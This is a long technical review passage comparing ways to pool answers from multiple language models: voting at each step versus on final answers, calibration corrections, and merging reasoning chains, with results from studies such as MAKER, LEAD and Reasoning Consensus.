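Recent studies of AI forecasting give better evidence about pooling rules, because they use questions with known outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news independently and each forecast the whole question. The researchers tested ways of pooling ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, where lower is better. The mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts 0.1142.

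The choice among these averages made almost no difference, probably because all ten forecasts came from the same system and seldom differed as much as those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Most of the benefit came from having a few forecasts instead of one. On a larger set of questions, accuracy improved sharply between one and five forecasts and only modestly between five and 15.

A language model asked to read the ten forecasts and write a better one scored 0.1168, worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found that the model gave too much attention to outliers. A different kind of supervisor did better, at 0.1125. It looked for disagreements, ran new searches to settle them and replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in the change. Part of its advantage therefore came from new evidence rather than better pooling.

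Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. In a chain of premises, this would produce an extreme form of the multiple-stage fallacy. With six steps, multiplying the hedged probabilities would give 5% instead of 38%.

They corrected the hedging by multiplying the log-odds of each pooled forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which moves the forecast away from 50%. An 80% forecast becomes 92%. The correction improved the mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The median of human superforecasters scored 0.1110, but the difference between the superforecasters and the complete system was not statistically significant.

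For a decomposed question, the result depends heavily on when the designer applies this correction. Suppose every participant gives 80% to each of six premises. Without a correction, the product is 26%. Correcting each premise before multiplying gives 59%, because the correction raises each 80%. Multiplying first and then correcting gives 14%, because the product is below 50% and the correction lowers it. The participants agree completely, so the pooling rule does not cause this gap. A designer should fit the correction on premises with known outcomes if it will adjust premises, and on whole questions with known outcomes if it will adjust final answers.

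Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined whether two weaker models can match a stronger one in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They used recorded ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups. In each group, they found the most accurate model and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. For each pair, they learned weights from about half of the forecasts and measured accuracy on the rest.

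| Pooling rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Log-odds pool with learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Log-odds pool with equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

The learned weighted sum was clearly the best of these rules, and it beat both members of the pair 96% of the time. But Peng and colleagues identified the winning pairs after seeing the test results, so the figure of 11 groups makes the method look easier to use than it is. A designer who picked a pair of weaker models at random would have matched the best model only 28% of the time. Their main test also assigned individual events to the two halves at random, so closely related events could appear in both, which may have inflated the results for the learned weights.

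Adding more models helped little. The learned weighted sum succeeded in 12 groups with three models instead of two, and in 11 with four or five. As a possible reason, Peng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Aitchison and colleagues, who found that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker model that makes different errors can add more than another strong one.

Learned weights need care when the designer multiplies the pooled forecasts. Peng and colleagues did not require the weights to add up to one, which lets the rule correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low. If the weights add up to 0.9 and all participants agree, assemble-first lowers the final answer by 10%. With six premises, pool-first lowers each premise by 10% and the final answer by 47%.

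Neither study compares pool-first with assemble-first, nor does the FutureSearch experiment on forecasting with subquestions. Alur and colleagues pooled only forecasts of whole questions. ForecastBench includes combined events, such as rain in both of two cities, but Peng and colleagues pooled the models' direct forecasts of each combined event rather than calculating its probability from separate forecasts for each city.

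## Long chains of dependent steps

In some tasks, each step starts from the result of the one before, as when a bookkeeper carries a balance from line to line. An error in one step then makes every later result wrong. If three copies of a model work on such a task, pool-first means voting on each step and starting all three copies on the next step from the winning result. Assemble-first means letting each copy finish the task alone and then voting on the three final results.

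In a long chain of dependent steps, one set of recorded subanswers isn't enough to compute the results of both pooling methods, because a vote at step 1 changes the question that the copies face at step 2. A fair comparison has to run the task once pooling subanswers and once pooling final answers.

### A hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a copy that starts a step from a correct result gets that step right 99% of the time. Suppose also that the copies' errors are independent and that any error makes the finished result wrong.

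With a vote at every step, the majority is right if all three copies are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

All 100 votes must be right, which has probability 0.9997¹⁰⁰ = 0.97.

A copy working alone finishes correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. At least two of the three do so with probability

0.366³ + 3 × 0.366² × 0.634 = 0.30

Both methods use 300 model calls, but voting at every step succeeds 97% of the time and voting on the finished chains only 30%. Voting at every step removes most errors before later steps build on them. Voting on the finished chains is even worse than using one copy because, under the jury theorem, majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. With 1,000 steps, voting at every step would still succeed 74% of the time with three copies and 99% with five, while a single chain would succeed about once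 in 23,000 attempts.

The 30% assumes that at least two of the three chains must be right. On tasks with many possible answers, failed chains may all give different answers, so two right chains can win a vote against seven wrong ones. At least two of nine chains are right 90% of the time, though running nine takes three times as many calls as the step-by-step vote. If someone can test the final answer, for example by running a program, one right chain is enough, and at least one of three is right 75% of the time.

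Errors within a chain are seldom independent. If independence is not assumed, a chain with the same 99% accuracy per step can succeed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time, according to bounds that Aksu (2026) proves for any sequence of steps in *Odds Law*. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured the dependence in models' written reasoning and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This clustering slightly raises the chance that a whole chain succeeds, because a second error does no further damage to a chain that the first has already spoiled. Handing work from one model to another can instead push accuracy below the product of the step accuracies, because handoffs can introduce errors of their own, as *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) notes in its study of value-added tax decisions.

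### Spare parts and spare machines

Engineers face a similar choice between duplicating a whole machine and duplicating each of its parts. Suppose a machine needs a pump and a valve, each of which works 90% of the time, and the budget allows a second one of each. Building a second complete machine gives a 96.4% chance that at least one machine works. Fitting the extra pump and valve to the first machine as spares gives 98.0%. The difference comes from cases where the pump fails in one set and the valve fails in the other, because only the machine with spares can combine the remaining pump and valve.

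Kuiti, Hazra and Finkelstein (2017), in *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System*, credit the general result to Barlow and Proschan and prove a version for machines that work when at least k of their n parts work, assuming the parts are independent but may differ in quality. Their proof shows that no pattern of failures exists in which the spare machine keeps the system working and the spare parts do not. This step uses no probabilities, so shared failures can shrink the advantage of spare parts but can't reverse it. Stronger comparisons, such as which design is more likely to fail in the next hour after lasting this long, need extra conditions if the parts are dependent or the spares differ from the originals. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) reviews these conditions.

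The engineering result also assumes that one working part is enough, as it is with pumps, where a broken one just stops pumping. Wrong answers look much like right ones, so an AI system needs a vote or a test to choose between them.

von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, dealt with machines in which even the vote can fail. Without correction, errors build up with every operation, and a long computation becomes useless. His remedy was to triplicate each stage and pass on the majority result. If the voting device fails with probability ε and each of its inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with a probability of at most ε + 3η². This requires the inputs to err independently and to agree whenever everything is working.

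If the voting devices fail at least one time in six, the error rate drifts towards 50% and the output becomes noise. If they fail less often, the error rate can settle slightly above their own. For example, it settles at about 10% when the devices fail 8% of the time. Von Neumann's full construction needed devices that fail less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with each additional stage, which he called impractical. He went on to design machines that carry each signal on a large bundle of wires.

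A language model system avoids that problem because ordinary software can count the votes and store the winner almost perfectly. But if a language model has to judge which answers match, the voting becomes unreliable again. If the matcher ruins 0.5% of steps, then however many copies vote, a 100-step chain succeeds at most 61% of the time.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the same problem for AI overseers. He wanted to combine many calls to a fast, weak agent into a slower, more capable one. If the combined agent makes ten calls, each with a 1% chance of failure, and a single failure can spoil the result, it fails almost 10% of the time. The failure rate grows again when the combined agent becomes the building block for a still more capable one. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for bringing the failure rate back down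 between these rounds.

He proposed drawing three agents, letting them talk, having each suggest an action, and then holding a vote in which each agent can approve several suggestions. If the agents fail independently 1% of the time, as in the 100-step example, two or more fail at the same time only about 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the scheme depends on the other two recognising good suggestions better than chance.

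Christiano also explained why this is harder than repeating a calculation. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each agent picks at random, and the agents with good answers can't recognise one another's as good. The failure rate then stays at 1%. In a sequence of actions, three good agents may have three different plans, and choosing one agent's first action commits the group to a plan that the other two may not know how to continue. The agents would therefore have to agree on the plan as well as the action. A bad agent that is much more capable than the others could also sway their discussion.

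The scheme assumes that failure is rare on every input. Christiano treated inputs on which the agent usually fails as a separate problem, "security amplification".

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest demonstration of voting at every step. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

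MAKER made a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each vote on each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then put the position from that answer into the next prompt. Replies counted as the same answer only if they matched exactly. Most moves needed only three valid replies.

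MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and generated a new one. Long replies were often a sign of confused reasoning. In one, the model wrongly treated a disk underneath another as free to move, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

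Long replies were too rare for discarding them to change the average error rate much, but it did more to reduce shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. With a higher length limit and software that repaired badly formatted replies, both were wrong far more often. A model's reasoning may already have gone wrong by the time it produces a badly formatted reply, so discarding the reply is safer than repairing it when a new one is easy to generate.

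### Why a small lead is enough

The success rate follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability that a reply is right, and suppose all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so these are also the odds that the vote is right. Writing r for (1 − p) / p, the probabilities are

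one step right = 1 / (1 + r^k)

all s steps right = 1 / (1 + r^k)^s

In the 100-step example, voting on each step until one answer leads by two votes succeeds 99% of the time, with an average of 2.04 votes per step. This succeeds more often than a fixed panel of three. It also uses about a third fewer calls, because the system collects more votes only when the first two disagree.

When failure is unlikely, its probability is close to s × r^k. To keep it below some small value δ, the lead must therefore satisfy

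k ≥ ln(s / δ) / ln(1 / r)

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, 1 / r is 99, so each extra vote in the lead allows a chain about 99 times as long.

| Lead | Longest chain with a 90% success rate, at 99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10 steps |
| 2 | 1,030 steps |
| 3 | 102,000 steps |
| 4 | 10 million steps |

If each step has an error rate of one in 1,000, a system that requires a two-vote lead at every step would finish the 20-disk puzzle 35% of the time, and one that requires a three-vote lead would finish it 99.9% of the time.

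Voting less often takes much more computation on long chains. If each step is right with probability p and the system votes once every m steps, a reply is completely right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the most common wrong answer contains one particular mistake and is otherwise right, which has probability (1 − p) × p^(m − 1). The right answer is still p / (1 − p) times as common as this wrong one, so the required lead hardly changes. But these two answers make up only p^(m − 1) of all replies, and the rest are wasted. The total computation is therefore about 1 / p^(m − 1) times what voting at every step would take.

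| Steps between votes | Cost compared with voting at every step, at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 500 | 150 times |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times |

If wrong answers are scattered, the second row gives the cost of voting only on finished chains for a 100-step task, and the last row gives it for a 1,000-step task. This comparison of the two orders is direct but theoretical, since Meyerson and colleagues did not run votes on finished solutions to the 20-disk puzzle.

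They conclude that systems should vote on the smallest possible steps. But their formula also shows that voting on modest groups of steps costs little more. At an error rate of one in 1,000, voting every 100 steps adds only about 10% to the cost. The formula also leaves out a saving, since fewer calls means sending the instructions fewer times. However, it assumes that a model is as accurate late in a long reply as at the start, which is often untrue.

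### What made the puzzle suitable

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy for solving the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a known plan. A short program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out how far language models can go without one.

Because the strategy was fixed, each move had only one right answer, and software could compare replies character by character. The steps were also very similar. In a smaller test without a supplied plan, the models split multiplication problems into parts themselves and voted on both the split and the answers. As Meyerson and colleagues raised the number of votes required, accuracy reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers.

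Errors in the puzzle were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives some support for this from a variant with shuffled disk labels, where the decline in accuracy over longer solutions fitted a build-up of small random errors. But the repeated-run test used a small sample. At one error in 1,000 steps, each run would contain only about ten errors. The test would reveal steps that often fail if they were fairly common, but it could easily miss a few hard steps among a million.

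The full run contained at least one such step, number 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies treated the first disk in a list as the top one. These replies proposed the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so exact matching split their votes. Comparing only the moves would have combined those votes and made the result closer.

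### Hard steps

In a follow-up, *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the method fails on a much shorter task, Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping. They again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each step. Most steps were easy, but models got a few wrong more than half the time, and extra votes could not fix those.

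The paper's own method, also called LEAD, first collects several answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, the model plans eight steps ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system uses these plans to vote on the disputed step. Looking ahead can reveal that a tempting move leads to a dead end. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

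| Model and length | One answer per step | Voting to a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 143 moves | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 168 moves | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 195 moves | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 255 moves | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 288 moves | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 224 moves | 0% | 100% | 84% |

Length alone does not explain the failures. With voting at every step, GPT-5.2 never completed the 255-move puzzle but nearly always completed the 288-move one, presumably because the shorter puzzle contained a step that it consistently got wrong. Where voting already worked, as it did for Qwen3 at 224 moves, looking ahead made the results slightly worse.

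One weakness of LEAD is that it accepts unanimous mistakes without looking ahead. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when agents' judgments are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different steps. A panel of several models might therefore solve steps that any number of copies of one model would get wrong, though they did not test this. Aksu's theory supports the idea. It implies that when voters share causes of error, extra votes can't reduce the error rate below some minimum, but only if those causes can push the group's accuracy on some questions below one half.

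### Less regular tasks

Studies of less regular tasks mostly test one order at a time. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulates how low-, middle- and high-income commuters change their travel habits from day to day. Each day, a vote among ten model replies decides which choices each group reinforces. Without the vote, the broad pattern remained but the results became more erratic, because one odd reply affected the next day's choices and the history the model saw later. The simulated choices have no right answer, so the experiment tests stability rather than accuracy.

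*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested votes on finished runs by agents that take a series of actions before answering. A majority vote of three runs was at most two percentage points more accurate than a single run. The paper attributes this to early wrong actions, which can send several runs down the same wrong path. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly 40% of questions unanswered. The experiment did not test voting on each action, so it can't show whether that would have prevented the early mistakes.

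### Steps that cannot be matched

Voting at every step requires the copies to be doing the same step. In open-ended research, one copy may begin by searching for a company's accounts and another by looking for news about its founder. Both may be good first steps, so a vote between them has no right answer. Letting the copies finish separately before pooling their work does not always solve the problem. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that voting does not work for long written answers, and that combining only the final answers discards the evidence each copy found.

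A compromise is to vote at checkpoints where the copies' results can be compared even if they were reached in different ways. For example, copies that extract figures from a set of accounts in different ways can vote on the completed table before the analysis starts. Judging by the cost formula, this should be affordable if a copy usually gets from one checkpoint to the next without an error. Steps written in free text have to be matched in some way before any vote.

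### When the majority is wrong

When copies vote on each step, a wrong vote affects every copy. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps are as easy as before, but each copy gets the remaining step right only 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake. With nine copies, the vote on that step is right 27% of the time. The other 73% of the time, all nine continue from the wrong result, even those that got the step right.

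If the nine copies work separately, each finishes correctly 15% of the time, and at least one succeeds 76% of the time. Voting on the finished results would usually fail, because the shared mistake is more common than the right answer. But a test suite or a proof checker could identify a correct result. A system with such a check can do better by keeping the chains separate, or by continuing from both answers whenever a vote is close.

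## Written and structured subanswers

So far, each subanswer has been a single value, such as a yes, a probability or the next position of some disks. Many tasks produce text instead, such as a diagnosis with its reasons or a page of a research report. A simple majority vote fails on five paragraphs that are all worded differently. Assemble-first avoids the problem if each model's text ends in a short answer that software can count. Pool-first has to split each text into parts, match the parts that mean the same thing, count how many models support each one, and recombine those with enough support.

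### From text to parts and back

Splitting usually means rewriting a text as separate claims. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, starts from 5,755 claims taken from 276 answers, or about 21 per answer. According to its guidelines, such claims can be too small. In a case about schizophrenia, one claim is that patients must have failed at least one conventional antipsychotic, and another is that they must have failed at least one second-generation drug. If a vote kept one claim and dropped the other, the result would include only half of the requirement. Fine splitting also removes the links expressed by words like "because" and "therefore", so the guidelines call for merging claims that depend on each other.

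Matching claims is difficult because similar wording can have opposite meanings. *SimulRAG* (2025), a system for long scientific answers, uses a language model to match claims. The model's prompt includes "turns up" and "goes up" as an example of equivalent wording, and "turns up" and "turns down" as an example of wording that isn't equivalent. A false match overstates a claim's support, while a missed match splits the support between two versions of the claim, as happened at one hard step of the MAKER puzzle run.

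A count of how many models mention a claim doesn't show why the others left it out. If two of five models mention a side effect, the other three may have rejected it, overlooked it or judged it too minor to include. Counting an omission as disagreement removes anything that only a minority noticed. As with missing subquestions, the remedy is to merge the lists and ask every model about each claim.

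Recombining can produce a whole that every author would reject. Suppose three models each recommend a prescription.

| | Drug | Dose | Times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | 1,000 mg | one |
| Model 2 | A | 500 mg | two |
| Model 3 | B | 1,000 mg | two |
| Majority | A | 1,000 mg | two |

Models 1 and 2 both prescribe 1,000 mg of drug A a day, and model 3 doesn't prescribe it at all. Taking the majority answer in each column gives 2,000 mg a day, twice what either of the first two models prescribes. The vote goes wrong because the right dose depends on the drug and the schedule. Pooling the total daily dose of each drug would avoid this particular error. A more general safeguard is to ask every model whether it would accept the finished text.

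### Voting on whole records or on fields

A structured record, such as a row in a database, is easier to pool than free text because its fields are already separate. Negi, Waskow and colleagues (2026) compared votes on whole records with votes on individual fields in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators*. Their models extracted opinions from laptop and restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, each opinion is a triplet of the thing discussed, the sentiment, and the words that express it. For "lobster ravioli was very salty", the correct triplet is (lobster ravioli, negative, salty). The harder task adds a category, such as food quality, to make a quadruple, and includes opinions that a review only implies.

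Three models of similar size labelled each sentence. Negi and colleagues then combined the labels in four ways:

- *Exact record voting* keeps a record if at least two models produced the same one.
- *Flexible record voting* also groups records that have the same sentiment and share words in both text fields. It keeps the most common version in any group that at least two models support.
- *Field voting* groups records that agree on at least half of their fields and share some text, with at most one record per model. If a group includes at least two models, it takes the majority for each field separately and breaks ties in favour of the model that did best in earlier tests.
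- *Adjudication* gives the sentence and all three sets of records to the model that did best in earlier tests, which writes the final set.

Record voting is assemble-first and field voting is pool-first. Both use the same recorded labels, so comparing their scores directly compares the two orders. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of returned records that are correct with the share of correct records that the method found. The triplet scores are averages over four sets of reviews, and the quadruple scores over two.

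| Task and model size | Best model in earlier tests | Exact record vote | Flexible record vote | Field vote | Adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets, about 4 billion parameters | 57.1 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Triplets, about 14 billion | 58.4 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| Triplets, about 30 billion | 60.4 | 61.4 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| Quadruples, about 4 billion | 21.7 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
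| Quadruples, about 14 billion | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Quadruples, about 30 billion | 22.1 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 | 29.8 |

One score printed in the paper for exact voting with the 14-billion-parameter models is identical to a score for the 30-billion-parameter models, so the average in the table instead uses the value that the paper's significance tests imply.

On triplets, exact record voting beat field voting at every model size. But flexible record voting, which is also assemble-first, did about as well as field voting. So most of exact voting's advantage seems to come from its strict matching, which discards doubtful records, rather than the order of pooling. On quadruples, strict matching discards too much. With the smallest models, exact voting found 16% of the correct records in restaurant reviews, while field voting found 27%.

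Field voting rarely combined fields from different models into a new record, and the records it did create this way were nearly always wrong. Across the three model sizes, it recombined fields in 84 of 8,468 triplets (1%) and 526 of 5,936 quadruples (9%). Only one of those triplets and 22 of those quadruples were correct, compared with 56% of the triplets and 20% of the quadruples that it copied whole from a model. Recombination happens only when models disagree, so it affects harder cases, but a success rate of 1% to 4% is still a good reason to flag recombined records for review.

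The adjudicator had the best score on quadruples at every size. Its largest gain was on restaurant reviews with the biggest models, where it scored 40.5 and the best single model scored 28.4. Unlike a vote, it can check the original sentence. In one laptop review, two of the three models put praise for battery life under "portability". Field voting kept that category, while the adjudicator changed it to battery quality, which matched the human label. With the biggest models, the adjudicator produced 585 correct quadruples and field voting produced 394. About two thirds of that lead came from records the adjudicator had recombined or added something new to.

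An adjudicator can also make results worse. On triplets, the 14-billion-parameter adjudicator scored below the best single model. Negi and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't reason at length before answering. Replacing it with a 4-billion-parameter model that did raised scores by about three to five points on the three sets of reviews with published results.

### Merging steps from twelve chains of reasoning

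In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the full procedure to free text. Four small models from different families each wrote three chains of reasoning for every question. A larger model split the twelve chains into steps and recorded which earlier steps, or premises, each one relied on. Software then grouped steps with similar meanings, and the larger model checked the groups. The result is a single graph that shows how many chains contain each step.

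A fact from the question has a weight equal to the share of chains that state it. For every later step,

weight = share of chains that state the step × average weight of its premises

If different chains reach a step from different sets of premises, the formula uses the set with the highest average. It weights the final answers in the same way, and the answer with the highest weight is selected.

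Suppose the twelve chains split six to six between answers X and Y, and all of them start from the same fact, which has a weight of 1. The six chains for X all use the same intermediate step, so its weight is 6/12 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight of X is 6/12 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chains for Y take different routes, and the most common intermediate step appears in only two of them. Its weight is 2/12 × 1 = 0.17, and the weight of Y is 6/12 × 0.17 = 0.08, so X wins. The vote was similarly tied on one of the test questions, about income tax, and the case for the wrong answer relied on a miscalculation that only two chains shared.

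The method mixes pool-first and assemble-first. It pools the steps, but it also multiplies each answer's weight by the share of chains that reached it, so it almost never overturns a clear majority. The formula also averages the premises' weights even when a step needs all the premises. Two premises with weights of 1 and 0.1 count as 0.55, although the conclusion fails if the weaker one is false.

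Parulekar and colleagues tested Reasoning Consensus on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, and ran each test three times. It was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote on the final answers of the same chains. It corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

Nearly all of the gain came from tied votes, which made up about 5% of cases. On these, majority voting has to choose at random among the tied answers and was right 40.9% of the time, while Reasoning Consensus was right 49.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference on ties is wide, from 0.4 to 16.9 points.

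The method also had a statistically significant lead on questions that need expert knowledge.

| Benchmark | Reasoning Consensus | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| US tax law | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.4% | 57.2% |
| Clinical medicine | 69.6% | 67.7% |

On these questions, correct chains tend to use the same facts and rules, so their steps support each other. On questions about stories, correct chains often take different routes, and the method did no better than voting. On logic questions whose correct answer is "uncertain", it did worse, at 75.8% compared with 79.7%. This may be because there are many ways to explain why something is uncertain, so those chains share fewer steps.

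Reasoning Consensus used 4.1 times as many tokens as majority voting, about half of them to split the chains into steps. In one of the three runs, majority voting improved from 67.4% with four chains to 68.9% with twelve. Majority voting might therefore have matched Reasoning Consensus if it had used the extra tokens for more chains, but Parulekar and colleagues didn't test this.

The result also depends on accurate splitting and matching. In the same run, Reasoning Consensus scored 69.9%, but using a smaller model to split and match lowered its score to 68.3%, below majority voting. Skipping the model's check of the groups lowered it to 67.5%, because the software then merged steps that made different claims in similar words, such as the same calculation with different numbers. Human reviewers agreed with 83% of the matches in a sample and with 98% of the decisions not to match.

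Merged reasoning can be better or worse than any of the chains it came from. In a puzzle about assigning people to tasks, the merged argument reached the right answer even though no single chain contained all of its steps, and two of the chains behind one step had voted for a different answer. The merged answer to a medical question was also right, but its steps contradicted each other even though each had support. Six chains supported a step that named one birth defect, omphalocele, while the conclusion named another, gastroschisis.

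### Pooling at each stage of a search

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MoSA, a system that pools subanswers during the search. This gives it a chance to correct an early mistake before it misleads the rest of a chain, which merging finished chains cannot do. MoSA builds a tree of partial solutions. At each point, one of four models proposes the next subquestion, and several models answer it. Each model then reads all the candidate subanswers and writes a new one. MoSA takes a majority vote over the old and new versions, adds the winning subanswer to the tree, and continues from there. The search explores several branches and favours those that lead to common final answers.

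The extra writing round is meant to keep good minority answers from being outvoted. If one of three models gives a good subanswer and two give bad ones, a simple vote is likely to fail. If all three then write good subanswers after reading the candidates, good subanswers outnumber bad ones four to two in total. But two persuasive bad subanswers could mislead the third model.

Yang and colleagues tested MoSA on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of commonsense questions, using four open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. MoSA averaged 79.97%. Voting on finished answers from the same four models averaged 77.87% with 128 answers per question, its best result, and 77.54% with 256. The largest gain was on the commonsense questions, where MoSA scored 76.4% and the vote on 128 answers scored 72.8%.

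The whole gain of 2.1 points cannot be attributed to the order of pooling, because MoSA also adds a search and the writing round. Without the writing round, MoSA averaged 78.98%, 1.1 points above the best vote on finished answers. With only one model in the search and no writing round, it averaged 77.63%. Using several models to propose subquestions and subanswers therefore helped, but none of these tests changed only the order of pooling.

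### Reading whole solutions and writing a new one

In a simpler design, one model reads every participant's complete solution and writes a new one, without the splitting and matching. The idea of combining several chains of reasoning was already common in 2023, when Wang and colleagues popularised voting on the final answers of many chains. That year, Jiang, Ren and Lin built LLM-Blender, which compared models' responses in pairs to rank them and used a trained model to fuse them.

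*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that voting on final answers discards correct work in reasoning chains that reach a wrong answer. A chain may solve the hard part of a problem and then make a mistake in the last line. A model that reads the full chains can reuse the correct part even if no other chain contains it.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, tested this design without special training. They gave each method four model calls. The new design used three for separate solutions and one for a combined solution, while majority voting used all four for separate solutions. With GPT-4o mini, the combined solution was right on 78.3% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.3% for voting, and on 42.2% of a set of hard science questions, compared with 40.4%. Voting was ahead by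 0.1 percentage points on easier arithmetic problems.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, AggLM, specifically for this job. It reads a problem and eight attempted solutions, then writes its own. During training, it received a reward if its final answer was right. They used every training example in which the most common answer was wrong, but only some of the easier ones. Training helped much less when they included none or all of the easier examples. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of 30 competition problems.

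| Source of the eight solutions | Majority vote | Same model without this training | AggLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 42.4% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.9% |

AggLM improved even the solutions of a model almost five times its size. Its advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and disappeared when most solutions agreed. In one geometry problem, all eight solutions were wrong, but AggLM checked them, combined their useful ideas and found the right answer. Writing a combined solution took about a third as many tokens as writing one from scratch.

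*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains one model both to generate solutions and to combine them. The model receives one reward if at least one solution in a varied set is right, and another for combining the solutions correctly.

Reading whole solutions helps less when few answers are possible. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that on a yes-or-no benchmark, voting was competitive with models that read the reasoning, but it fell behind on competition mathematics and on multiple-choice questions with more options. When only two answers are possible, a wrong answer needs more than half the votes to win.

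Open-ended writing may have no short final answer to count. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches documents and writes answers. On one benchmark, when a model read five of the agent's answers and wrote a new one, the new answer was better than any of the five in 23.7% of cases. Adding more answers helped less after 15, possibly because the combined text became too long.

### Accuracy and ease of checking

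The direct comparisons give little reason to expect higher accuracy from pooling parts of text. Field voting scored about the same as flexible record voting, and Reasoning Consensus gained 0.4 points over majority voting at about four times the cost. The larger gains came from models that read complete answers. Parulekar and colleagues also tested such a design, Mixture-of-Agents, in which models read each other's answers and rewrite their own over three rounds. It scored 70.3% with about half as many tokens as Reasoning Consensus, though scores ranged from 68.7% to 72.1% across the three runs.

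The case for pooling subanswers is stronger when people have to follow the reasoning. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 graduate students to find the main point behind the majority answer and the step where the competing answers diverged. Each student saw six questions, two in each of three formats.

| Format | Correct | Median time | Median effort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Consensus graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
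| Twelve chains and a vote count | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

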